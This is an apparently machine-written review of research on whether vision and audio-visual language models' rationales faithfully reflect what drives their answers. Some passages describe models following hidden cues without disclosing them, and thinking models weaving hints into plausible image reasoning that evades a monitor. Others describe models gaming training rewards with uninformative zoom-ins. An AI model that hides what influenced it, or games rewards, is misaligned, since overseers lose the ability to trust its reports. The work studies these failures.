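Ma and colleagues studied errors that arise naturally. They found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in R1-Onevision-7B's reasoning and in its answers. While the model wrote its answers, the picture received less than 4% of the attention that went to either the picture or the reasoning. They conclude that hallucinations start in the reasoning and reach the answer through attention.

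These measurements fit that account but don't establish it. A model that misreads a picture may repeat the mistake in its answer even if the answer doesn't depend on its reasoning. A low share of attention to the video is also normal after a long text, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues showed that answers can draw on a video through other tokens. The planted errors are better evidence because planting them changed the text but not the video.

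In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) corrected steps instead. They had 11 models answer 7,031 medical questions in three stages: describing the image, recalling medical knowledge and combining the two. When they replaced the model's description with a reference version and had the model continue from there, average accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points, depending on the dataset.

So the answers depend on what the description says, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the reference reasoning, and the researchers kept only reasoning that supported the correct answer. For a question about what an image shows, a correct description may already contain the answer.

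### Which steps contain the inventions?

Ma and colleagues found that R1-Onevision-7B hallucinates about five times as often in steps where it follows associations as in other steps. They call these steps "divergent thinking". They split the model's rationales into segments, GPT-5 classified each segment as divergent or normal, and three graduate-level annotators checked the labels.

The labels may partly explain the result, because a segment that stops describing the picture will seem associative and is also more likely to mention things that aren't there. Even at five times the rate, divergent segments could contain a minority of the inventions. If one segment in ten were divergent, these segments would contain only about 36% of them.

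In the medical study, errors usually began in the description. Averaged over the four datasets, Gemini 3 Flash had errors in 25.8% of its descriptions, 4.0% of its knowledge steps and 2.3% of its final reasoning steps. The rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, were 41.9%, 18.7% and 4.8%. Yang and colleagues corrected the earlier stages before scoring a later one, so these rates exclude inherited errors. But on MedXpertQA, a collection of difficult medical questions, correcting the knowledge steps raised accuracy by 33.4 points, compared with 13.8 for correcting the description.

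*Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) also traces most kinds of error on pictures of visual illusions and anomalies to an initial misperception rather than faulty logic. It describes another problem, in which models extract the right information from the picture but abandon it while reasoning because it conflicts with what they expect.

These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. The three-stage format in *ClinHallu* puts the image description first, so most visual errors will be there. Ma and colleagues had their model describe everyday photographs in detail, which gave it many chances to drift from an object in the picture to one that often appears beside it.

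### A score for words that don't fit the picture

To find divergent steps automatically, Ma and colleagues use a score called visual entropy. A language model's last layer turns internal vectors into probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers apply it to the vectors of the *m* image tokens, so that each part of the picture has a probability for each possible word. For a word *y* and a picture *v*, the score is

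$$E(y, v) = \frac{1}{\log m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log \frac{1}{q_i}$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the word at image token *i*. Ma and colleagues say that the score runs from 0 to 1, but this is only guaranteed if the *m* probabilities are first rescaled to add up to one. The score is then low for a word tied to one part of the picture and high for a word spread evenly across it.

If the word that the model is about to write scores above 0.5, the method lowers the probability of every candidate word *y* according to its own score:

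$$\hat{p}_t(y) = p_t(y)\, e^{-\alpha E(y, v)}$$

The researchers set α to 0.75. Suppose a picture has four image tokens. The rescaled probabilities for "clock" are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives a score of 0.12. Those for "soup" are all 0.25, which gives a score of 1. If the model's own probabilities are 0.5 for "soup" and 0.4 for "clock", the rule lowers them to 0.24 and 0.37, so "clock" becomes the more likely word.

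The rule reduced hallucination in all three models that Ma and colleagues tested:

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>) | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT-3B | 23.8% → 16.0% | 59.8% → 60.9% |
| PixelReasoner-7B | 22.0% → 15.4% | 62.6% → 64.0% |
| R1-Onevision-7B | 23.2% → 15.8% | 64.1% → 65.0% |

Shorter descriptions may explain part of the improvement on CHAIR. But accuracy also rose by two to three points on POPE's adversarial questions, which description length can't affect.

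It is less clear whether the rule detects a mode of thinking. The image tokens' probabilities are fixed before the model starts writing, so a word gets the same score wherever it appears in the rationale. The score therefore identifies words that fit the picture poorly rather than moments when the model stops using it. Segments labelled divergent did have higher scores, but this would also happen if they contained more words for things that aren't visible.

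### Does the trouble start at "however"?

Qian and colleagues use a different entropy, which does change as the model writes. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{w} p_t(w) \log p_t(w)$$

The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary, and the researchers call entropy above 1.0 high. With natural logarithms, three equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.1. Entropy peaked at transition words such as "However" and "Therefore". According to Qian and colleagues, more than 70% of errors come right after such high-entropy points, and errors are three times as common around transition words as in ordinary description. Attention to the picture in the middle layers also dropped at these points, which they interpret as a shift toward relying on language priors.

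The 70% figure is hard to assess without knowing how much of the text closely follows such a point. The paper's detailed analysis also gives "over 70%" as the share of transition words that have high entropy, which is a different measure. The threefold error rate is more informative because it accounts for how often these words occur. But high entropy doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain about the picture. After a finished sentence, "However", "So" and "The" may all be reasonable ways to continue. A model may also write "however" more often on difficult questions, where errors are more likely anyway.

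The models rarely recovered by themselves. They spontaneously reflected on what they had written in only four of 63 cases. When prompted to reflect, they corrected the error in eight of 72 cases. In one example, the model wrote "Let me check" but its attention to the picture stayed low, which Qian and colleagues call "pseudo reflection".

The proposed remedy, V-STAR, trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B further with reinforcement learning. It gives the model one reward for correct answers and another if its middle layers pay enough attention to the picture at high-entropy points. V-STAR also inserts an instruction to reflect after some answers and lets the model continue. It then deletes the instruction and trains the model on the texts that ended in a correct answer, so that the model learns to reflect without being told.

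V-STAR raised the model's score on the hallucination benchmark MMHalu from 3.50 to 4.12, and its accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 68.8% to 72.6%. Rewarding only correct answers raised them to 3.81 and 69.7%, which is half of the gain on MMHalu but only about a quarter of the gain on RealWorldQA. After V-STAR, attention to the picture rose when the model paused to reflect, but the training rewarded that rise, so it is weak evidence that the model was checking anything.

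### Does a model look again when it writes that it will?

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tests this with a procedure called VisualSwap. A model first reasons about a picture. The researchers then replace the picture with a very similar one that has a different answer, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the model's own text, and let it continue. In one pair, a marked angle changes from 60° to 50°, and the model keeps calculating with 60°.

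The test has 800 pairs of pictures, with 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Human annotators used an image generator to make the altered versions. Five volunteers checked samples of the pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

All 15 open models in the test did much worse after the swap. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. The 88.8% is its accuracy on the first pictures, however, and it scored 84.4% on the replacements when it saw them without any earlier reasoning. The fair comparison therefore shows a fall of about 50 points. The table makes the same comparison for the six models that have both an instruct and a thinking version:

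| Model | Instruct: replacement alone → after swap | Thinking: replacement alone → after swap | Thinking fall ÷ instruct fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5% → 46.6% | 75.8% → 36.6% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.5% → 49.6% | 79.0% → 26.6% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.5% → 61.8% | 81.8% → 36.6% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.8% → 61.3% | 84.4% → 34.1% | 2.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 57.0% → 29.0% | 76.0% → 19.6% | 2.0 |
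| Kimi-VL | 46.3% → 21.4% | 65.4% → 27.4% | 1.5 |

The paper describes thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable as instruct models. That fits the three larger Qwen3-VL models if accuracy on the first pictures is the baseline, but the ratio is smaller elsewhere. Two older thinking models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by 19 and 24 points, about as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, which fell by 20.

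Many of the wrong answers seem to come directly from the earlier text. In 80 cases, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking was wrong both before and after the swap, and in 72 of them it repeated the same mistake. The added sentence did not cause the errors, since accuracy was 35.3% when the researchers swapped the picture at a point where the model had written something like "wait" on its own.

The same model recovered to 85.4% when the user sent a new message asking it to check the image. The replacement picture and the earlier reasoning were the same as before.

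### Is it reasonable for a model to trust its own notes?

A picture doesn't normally change while a model is answering, so the model has some reason to rely on what it has already written. Suppose its notes are right 88.8% of the time, a fresh look at the picture is right 84.4% of the time, and the errors are independent. When only one of the two is right, it will be the notes in 59% of cases. A model that noticed a conflict could then reasonably keep its first answer.

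The swap is less artificial than it seems, though. The model processes the whole input again with the replacement picture, so it has no record of the first one. Its input is one picture followed by notes that don't match it, as it would be if the model had misread the picture. A real misreading may be even harder to correct, because the model has already got that detail wrong once.

When the picture was replaced with a completely unrelated one, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected the change in only 35.6% of cases while continuing its own text, but in 98.3% when a user asked it to check. Trust in its earlier text can't explain the lower rate either, because a model that had looked at the new picture should at least have mentioned that the picture was unrelated to the question.

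Another objection is that a user's request to check implies that something is wrong. The researchers tried to separate the effect of such a hint from that of a new message, again with Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking and the similar pictures:

| What follows the earlier reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Wait, let me check the image again", in the model's own text | 34.1% |
| Markers for a new user message, with no words in it | 37.9% |
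| A warning of an image mismatch, in the model's own text | 47.8% |
| A user message asking the model to check the image again | 85.4% |

The warning is a much stronger hint of error than the user's request, but it helped far less, so such a hint is not enough to explain the recovery. The source of the hint may matter, because training teaches models to act on what users write. Acting on what users write can also lead to errors. *MM-Snowball* (2026) sets up conversations in which a user's question assumes the picture contains an object that isn't there, and later questions build on that assumption.

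A useful control would be to make the same request when the picture hasn't changed. If the model then gave up many correct answers, part of the recovery would come from deferring to the user. But deference alone can't produce 85.4%, since the request doesn't include the new answer and the model has to get it from the picture.

The researchers' main reply to both objections is that the model can detect the change but attends too little to the picture. In one of the layers they examined, the user's request raised attention to the picture about twice as much as the model's own "wait" did. Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens while the model continued its own text also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 36.6% to 54.8%, which is direct evidence that too little attention to the picture causes part of the failure. The change recovered only 18 of the 39 points lost in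 the swap. Tools that fetch a close-up are another way to make the model look at the picture again.

The swap test requires adding words to a model's own reply, which the interfaces of closed models don't allow. Gemini 3 Flash Preview could therefore take only the version with a user request, and it scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% in ordinary use. This suggests it can use a new picture when asked, but it is unknown whether it would look again unprompted.

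## Does the cited evidence actually decide the answer?

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a harbour and asks what colour the flag on the smallest boat is. The model zooms in on the boat, writes "The close-up shows a red flag" and answers "red". Every word may be true, but the model could have seen the flag before it zoomed, or guessed red because many flags are red. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by changing the photograph, the close-up or the text, but each test leaves something open:

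| Change | If the answer changes | If the answer stays "red" |
|---|---|---|
| The flag in the photograph turns blue, and the model starts again | The answer depends on the picture, but the written reason may have played no part. | The model probably guessed, or it missed the edit. |
| A close-up of empty water replaces the real one, and the text stays | The close-up mattered, or the odd replacement confused the model. | The model didn't need the close-up at that point. It may have read the colour in the full photograph or in its own text. |
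| The sentence now says "blue" | The answer follows the text, wherever the text came from. | The model ignored the sentence, or rejected it after using the picture. |

### Do close-ups affect the answer?

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepEyes and PixelReasoner, two models that zoom in on images while they reason. They either replaced the close-ups with other parts of the image or had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. The questions, from V* Bench and HR-Bench, concern small details in high-resolution images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for altered text and then for altered close-ups. The last row shows results for a model trained with the researchers' own remedy.

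| Model | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 / −1.1 | −13.3 / −0.8 | −9.0 / +0.1 |
| PixelReasoner | −8.2 / −1.6 | −4.5 / −0.1 | −3.2 / −0.6 |
| With the remedy | −17.8 / −3.7 | −17.8 / −0.6 | −16.9 / −1.7 |

Altered close-ups had no statistically significant effects on DeepEyes or PixelReasoner. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the visual evidence in their rationales.

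Changing the close-ups while keeping the text the same doesn't quite show that the model ignored them. If a model used a close-up to write "the flag is red" and then answered from that sentence, the close-up did decide the answer, but swapping it afterwards would have no effect. Inserting a false sentence is also not equivalent to swapping in a random piece of the image, because the sentence can point to a particular wrong answer, while the piece of image usually points to none.

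The content of the close-ups is a better reason for doubt. GPT-4o could answer the V* Bench questions from the close-ups alone for 59% of DeepEyes's rationales and 41% of PixelReasoner's. *CodeV* (2025) reports correct answers whose close-ups missed the object in question, and *FaithEyes* (2026) cites a figure that only about half of correct answers had a close-up showing the object. If a close-up leaves out a flag, for example, it can hardly have revealed the flag's colour. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), which covers six such models, reports that the benefit of zooming comes from a minority of attempts. Most of the other tool calls were unrelated to the answer or came in an incoherent order.

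Liu and colleagues blame the training rewards. The models were rewarded for correct answers and for including close-ups in the right format, whatever the close-ups showed, so a model can get both rewards by zooming in anywhere and answering from its text. A comparison of different rewards from the same starting point supports this explanation. When the reward encouraged zooming without checking the result, the close-ups became much less informative as training went on.

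Their remedy adds a bonus for useful close-ups:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m$$

Here *r<sub>s</sub>* is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the close-ups alone and 0 if it can't. The factor *r<sub>m</sub>* favours small close-ups. It is the average number of close-up tokens over several attempts at the same question, divided by the number in this attempt. If the average is 400 and this attempt uses 200, *r<sub>m</sub>* is 2. Without this factor, the model learned to submit very large close-ups, sometimes the whole picture.

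With the bonus, the close-ups were enough for a correct answer in 76% of cases on V* Bench and 45% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 41% and 34% for PixelReasoner. Altering the close-ups now had a significant effect on V* Bench, but not on the HR-Bench averages. The model also became more sensitive to mistakes in its text, and the text still influenced it far more than the close-ups did. The bonus makes close-ups more informative, but it doesn't depend on whether the model uses them.

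Evidence can affect an answer and still support the wrong option. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one. A view of the woman's umbrella should make "red" more likely when the question is about her, but not when it is about the boy. The study uses a transfer score, from 0 to 1, to measure how much of the evidence's effect moves to the new correct option when the question changes. One method of adding evidence to Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 84.6% accuracy but a transfer score of only 0.07. The study's own method reached 83.3% and 0.65. Judged by accuracy alone, the first method looks slightly better, even though its evidence mostly kept supporting the old option.

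### Scoring a rationale step by step

Uppaal and colleagues leave aside what caused the answer and check whether each observation is true. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, first describes the picture. It then splits the rationale into steps, labels each one as perception or reasoning, and marks every perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the picture. The Unfaithful Perception Rate is

$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

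The rationale about the woman with the hat has three perception steps, and the one about the scarf is false, so the rationale's UPR is 33%. If the model then inferred that she had dressed for the cold, that would be a reasoning step and wouldn't count toward the UPR, even though it depends on the scarf.

To check the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, two people labelled the rationales for 300 questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with them was 0.93 for telling perception from reasoning and 0.69 for faithfulness. The researchers regard anything above 0.6 as acceptable. The judge therefore separates observations from inferences well, but its verdicts on whether the observations are faithful are rough, so small differences in UPR mean little.

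Uppaal and colleagues also repair rationales. A detector finds the first unfaithful perception step, and the model rewrites only that step, with a limited number of attempts, before continuing from the corrected text. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL-7B on MMVP, a perception benchmark:

| Detector | UPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
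| ThinkLite-VL-7B itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the rationales became almost as accurate as with Claude, but the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly than it did without repairs. More accurate observations therefore don't guarantee better answers. The fall in UPR with Claude may be partly circular, because another Claude model computes the score and may share the detector's mistakes.

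Even a UPR of zero wouldn't rule out that the model chose its answer for a reason it never wrote down.

### Do models mention what changed their answer?

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, looked for such unwritten reasons by removing a single object, such as a backpack, from a photograph. Each model answered the same question about both versions. The shift in its answer is half the total change in the probabilities of the options:

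$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|p_k^{\text{original}} - p_k^{\text{edited}}\right|$$

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the probability of "no" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift is 0.3. The main measure, vCCT, is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the model's explanations mention the object. A vCCT of zero means the model mentions influential objects no more often than irrelevant ones.

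Across eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of pictures, the average correlation was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other when the models reasoned before answering. When they answered first and explained afterwards, it was 0.30 and 0.26. All four averages are weak, but the correlation was higher with explaining afterwards in all 16 comparisons.

An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, so vCCT measures whether explanations mention what influenced the answer, not whether they helped cause it. Noise may also explain some of the gap. When the image editor recreated the picture without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in 8.0% of cases if it reasoned first and 3.6% if it answered first. With the object removed, the figures were 13.8% and 9.4%. Answers given after reasoning seem to vary more for reasons unrelated to the object, which would weaken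 the correlation.

Other experiments add a misleading cue instead of removing evidence. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used written hints and visual cues, such as a thicker box around one object. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were much more likely to mention the cues that swayed them than other models, which almost never did. But even these reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than written ones. In some rationales, the model argued for the correct answer and then abruptly switched to another, which can alert a reader to a hidden influence.

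Mentioning a cue doesn't mean resisting it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons, using 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues. They then added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong option, with or without a written hint endorsing the same option:

| Cues | Chose the endorsed wrong option | Did so without mentioning any cue |
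|---|---|---|
| Marks in the picture | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and a written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With the written hint, the rationales disclosed far more, but the model made more errors. In 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the rationale mentioned only the written hint, so a score that credits mentioning any cue would not show how often the model left out the marks. Asking the model to give its evidence and acknowledge cues cut silent errors on 40 matched scenes from six to none, but total errors stayed at 39.

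Recent closed models also follow cues without mentioning them in some settings. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna chose the wrong option endorsed by the cue in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned a cue. It did not follow the cues in any of 48 cases with recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. These samples are too small to rank the models.

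### Does the reasoning matter, or only the answer inside it?

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also found a problem with tests that change the text. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and supplied the start of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's response before it chose an option. The model got three right when given the rationale it had written with the cues present, and 30 when given one it had written without them. But it got 38 right when given only the answer from the attempt without cues. When they kept the rationale but removed whatever identified the answer, it got one right.

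The better rationale may therefore have helped mostly because it contained the answer. The last condition doesn't prove that visual reasoning is useless, because the edited rationales contained mostly generic strategy. But when altering a rationale changes the model's answer, that may show only that the model copies a stated conclusion.

How much the reasoning contributes also depends on the model and the task. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut rationales short at successive points and asked the model for an answer each time. Across 18 models, the eventual answer was often already the most probable one before the rationale began or within its first few steps. On the maths benchmark MathVerse, though, thinking models became steadily more accurate as they used more of their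 reasoning, while instruct models hardly changed. On the easier science questions of ScienceQA, extra steps made little difference to most models.

### Must a faithful reason mention every cue?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a rationale can be incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influenced a large network. A hint may change how a model reasons, and the rationale may then express that reasoning accurately without mentioning the hint.

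They tested this on questions without images. In three small models, at least 80% of the rationales behind hinted answers failed to mention the hint. To see whether such rationales still affected the answer, the researchers combined the original question *x*, without the hint, with the rationale *c<sub>h</sub>* that the model had written after seeing the hint. The effect that passes through the rationale is

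$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

where *c* is the rationale written without the hint and *p<sub>h</sub>* is the probability of the hinted answer. If that probability is 0.1 with the original rationale and 0.4 with the other one, the effect is 0.3. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets. These rationales were therefore part of the cause and not merely excuses written after the fact.

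Sampling more rationales also made it more likely that at least one would mention the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For subtler hints, such as black squares marking an option, extra samples barely raised that chance for the small models. Users usually see only one rationale.

The objection is right about what caused the answer, but it doesn't help much with oversight. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to invent a visual detail that favours option B, and the detail then leads it to answer B. The opinion did affect the answer through the rationale, but a reader would think the picture had decided it. Knowing about the professor's opinion would matter more to that reader than knowing that the invented detail helped cause the answer.

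### What can a reader learn from a rationale?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rationales are not enough to explain a model's behaviour without further verification, but recommends still using them for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all rationales are faithful, and they also want other tests alongside the text, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

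Rationales are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A reader who has the picture can check a rationale's observations, and a false one is a good reason to distrust the answer. But true observations may not have influenced the answer, and an outside hint may have led to the conclusion even if the rationale doesn't mention one.

Long, fluent rationales can make it harder to tell what decided an answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put maths problems entirely inside images and added written hints that pointed to wrong answers. Another model then monitored the rationales. When it knew that there might be a hint, it could often detect the hint's influence on thinking models, because they tended to mention the hint. When it had to judge only whether the text or the image had driven the answer, it did worse on thinking models than on instruct models. The thinking models worked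 the hint into what looked like reasoning about the image, while the instruct models' shorter rationales contradicted the image more visibly. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, did about as well as the first in a limited check. People who monitor real systems usually don't know which hint to look for either.

When an answer matters, it is safer to repeat the question with the suspected influence removed. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray and cite a shadow on the left lung, when the doctor's note also mentions pneumonia. Someone could rerun the model once without the note and once with the shadow edited out. Editing an unrelated part of the X-ray would show how much the answer varies anyway. If the diagnosis disappears when the note is removed but survives without the shadow, the note probably decided it, even if the rationale describes the lung accurately. Menzat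 and colleagues mention a medical study by Moll and colleagues that makes clinically based changes to both images and text in this way.

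## What changes when a model hears as well as sees?

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) pairs a video of a helicopter flying over a city with another video's soundtrack of a crying baby and a child talking. When asked what it hears, the open audio-visual model Qwen2.5-Omni reports a helicopter and calls the sound "clear and distinct". It mentions the child only as background noise.

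A model that takes both video and audio can use one in place of the other. For example, it might see a helicopter and say "I hear a helicopter" while ignoring the soundtrack. This is hard to notice because helicopters in view can usually be heard, so the statement is usually true even when it isn't based on the sound.

Some vision-language models cite audio even though they have no audio encoder and so cannot hear it. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that up to 31.6% of these models' references were to audio.

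### Why ordinary videos are a poor test of hearing

Many questions about videos with sound can be answered from the picture or the sound alone. *EvaOmni* (2026) gives an example from the benchmark WorldSense in which the video shows two people playing the violin, which is enough to pick the right option. In another example, the soundtrack states the answer. *OmniReasoning* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the questions in recent audio-visual benchmarks can be answered without audio.

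*AVHBench* (2024) tests whether what a model hears causes errors about what it sees, and vice versa. Some of its yes/no questions are about sounds that the picture might suggest, and others are about visible things that the sound might suggest. In a third task, the model judges whether the sound and picture belong together, and in a fourth it writes a caption. In tests from 2025, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B correctly answered 71.7% of the questions about sounds and 80.7% of those about visible things. It scored 49.6% on the matching task, which is close to chance.

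Selvakumar and colleagues doubt that the video in AVHBench misleads models much. On the questions about sounds, they report 75.6% accuracy with the video and 73.0% without it. If the video had caused many of the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy.

### What happens when sound and picture disagree?

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) created a sharper conflict in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*. Their benchmark, MMA-Bench, has 658 short clips in which a visible object makes the only notable sound, plus a copy of each clip with a different sound. For every clip, the model chooses the class that best describes the picture and the one that best describes the sound.

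| Model | Picture question: matched → swapped | Sound question: matched → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% → 95.3% | 60.4% → 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9% → 94.1% | 59.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% → 83.7% | 57.4% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% → 58.7% | 46.6% → 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after retraining | 94.7% → 94.4% | 88.1% → 79.8% |

A false soundtrack hardly affected the Gemini models' answers about the picture, but a false picture made their answers about the sound much worse. The smaller Qwen model lost about 20 points on both kinds of question.

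The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with either the sound or the picture removed. With a silent soundtrack, it got 54.4% of the sound questions right, compared with 46.6% with the real sound. (The paper's text gives 46.6% as the silent result, but its tables list that figure for the intact clips.) With black frames instead of a picture, it still got 45.3% of the picture questions right, so it can also infer sights from sounds. However, the answer options were all object or sound classes, so the model had little opportunity to answer that there was nothing to hear or see.

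For the retraining, Chen and colleagues took 1,207 other clips and paired each with its own soundtrack and ten false ones. The model learned to answer both questions about every version. Afterwards, it got 82.5% of the sound questions right with black frames and 16.2% with a silent soundtrack. The low score is a good sign, since the answer can't be heard in silence, but the model may have named a wrong sound instead of reporting the silence.

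The retraining used the same kind of clips and questions as the test, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. On AVHBench, accuracy rose by 8.2 points for questions about sounds and 4.7 for questions about visible things, while the matching score stayed at 49.6%. Even after retraining, the model answered only 28.6% of sound questions correctly when a false one-line caption came before the question, although the sound and picture agreed.

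*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) measures how strongly the image and the sound each affect a model's answer. On 65 questions about sound, the image had an effect of 1.68 on the paper's base model and the sound had an effect of 1.64. On 27 questions about the picture, the image's effect rose to 5.01, while the sound's was nearly unchanged at 1.57.

### Can models tell that sound is missing, late or wrong?

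*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of accidents, such as falls and skiing crashes, that strongly suggest a particular noise. Its test, THUD, edits the soundtrack in three ways. *Mute* replaces it with silence, *Swap* replaces it with the sound of another video, and *Shift* moves it earlier or later. *Shift* tests whether a model follows events over time, because the right sound is present but at the wrong moment.

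| Model | Timing: intact → shifted | Presence of sound: intact → muted | Fit of sound: intact → swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9% → 46.5% | 100% → 13.4% | 93.6% → 18.3% |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2% → 20.1% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 90.1% → 15.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9% → 9.9% | 99.3% → 2.1% | 89.4% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100% → 1.4% | 95.1% → 0% | 75.4% → 37.3% |

The scores on intact videos mean little by themselves, because a model that labels every video as in sync gets 100% on them. Qwen3-Omni did almost that. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on shifted clips, but it also mislabeled nearly half of the intact ones. It was still somewhat sensitive to timing, since it detected large shifts more often than small ones on a second collection of videos.

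Wen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Omni to check the sound. Training examples paired an edited video with a good answer that points out the edit and a bad answer that describes what one would expect from the picture. The model first learned to imitate the good answers. In a second stage, direct preference optimisation, it learned to make good answers more probable relative to bad ones. This stage used about 10,000 examples, including ordinary videos to preserve the model's general abilities.

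Accuracy on timing rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. If a third of the clips were intact, a model would get about the first score by nearly always answering "in time". On the second collection of videos, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 56.4%, so some of the skill carried over. Results on four general benchmarks changed by at most three points. Imitation alone, even with ordinary videos mixed in, raised timing accuracy to 76.1% but cut accuracy on the general benchmark Video-MME from 69.2% to 43.8%.

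The paper's main result is an average gain of 28 percentage points across the three kinds of edit. Achieving it required a small additional set of *Mute* and *Swap* examples, because training on timing had barely helped with silence or false soundtracks. The model seems to have learned each check separately, since a general habit of listening should have improved its performance on those too.

### Does the model register sounds that it doesn't report?

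Selvakumar and colleagues searched the internals of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B for the missing sounds. They used 500 clips, half with their own soundtrack and half with one chosen to be as unlike the picture as possible. The model described what it saw and heard, and a judge model compared its description with captions of the picture and the sound. Its descriptions of the sound scored 60 out of 100 on matched clips and 23 on mismatched ones. The judge's scores for sound agreed well with those of two people (rank correlation 0.82).

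Even the 60% probably overstates how well the model uses sound. When the researchers stopped the generated words from attending to the sound on matched clips, the model's score for describing the sound fell by only about 10%. The model could infer much of the soundtrack from the picture.

To see what the model had registered, they applied its last layer to the vectors of the audio tokens, much as Ma and colleagues did with image tokens. This turned the vectors into words such as "keyboard" and "horse", sometimes in Chinese. The judge found 61.4% of the audio content in these words. For another model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, the decoded words contained 75.4% of the content on mismatched clips, but the model's descriptions scored only 22.1%.

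The two figures in each pair are not directly comparable, because the internal score measures how many of the real sounds appear among the decoded words, while the description score also penalises invented sounds. But this difference in scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, since some real sounds appeared among the decoded words and were missing from the description.

An attention knockout gives more direct evidence that the picture interferes. The researchers asked only for a description of the sound and blocked the generated words' attention to the video in nine adjacent layers at a time. On mismatched clips, blocking the deep layers improved the score by a relative 50% or so. If the score started near 23%, that would raise it to about 35%, still far below the 60% for matched clips, though the paper describes the result as approaching that level. Some of the gain may come from the model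 inventing fewer sounds rather than reporting more real ones.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that the same model doesn't need direct access to video or sound in its deep layers, which conflicts with the evidence here that those layers are important. However, the model answered with a single letter in their study and wrote a description in this one.

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the preference for vision arises because developers often build an audio-visual model by adding hearing to a vision-language model, or train it mostly on visual examples. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as Qwen2.5-Omni's base model, the same video without sound, along with the text that Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. For words about sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's choice was also the base model's first choice in 66% of cases and among its top three in 85%. In the helicopter clip, the words about the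 helicopter were the base model's first choices, but "child speaking" was not.

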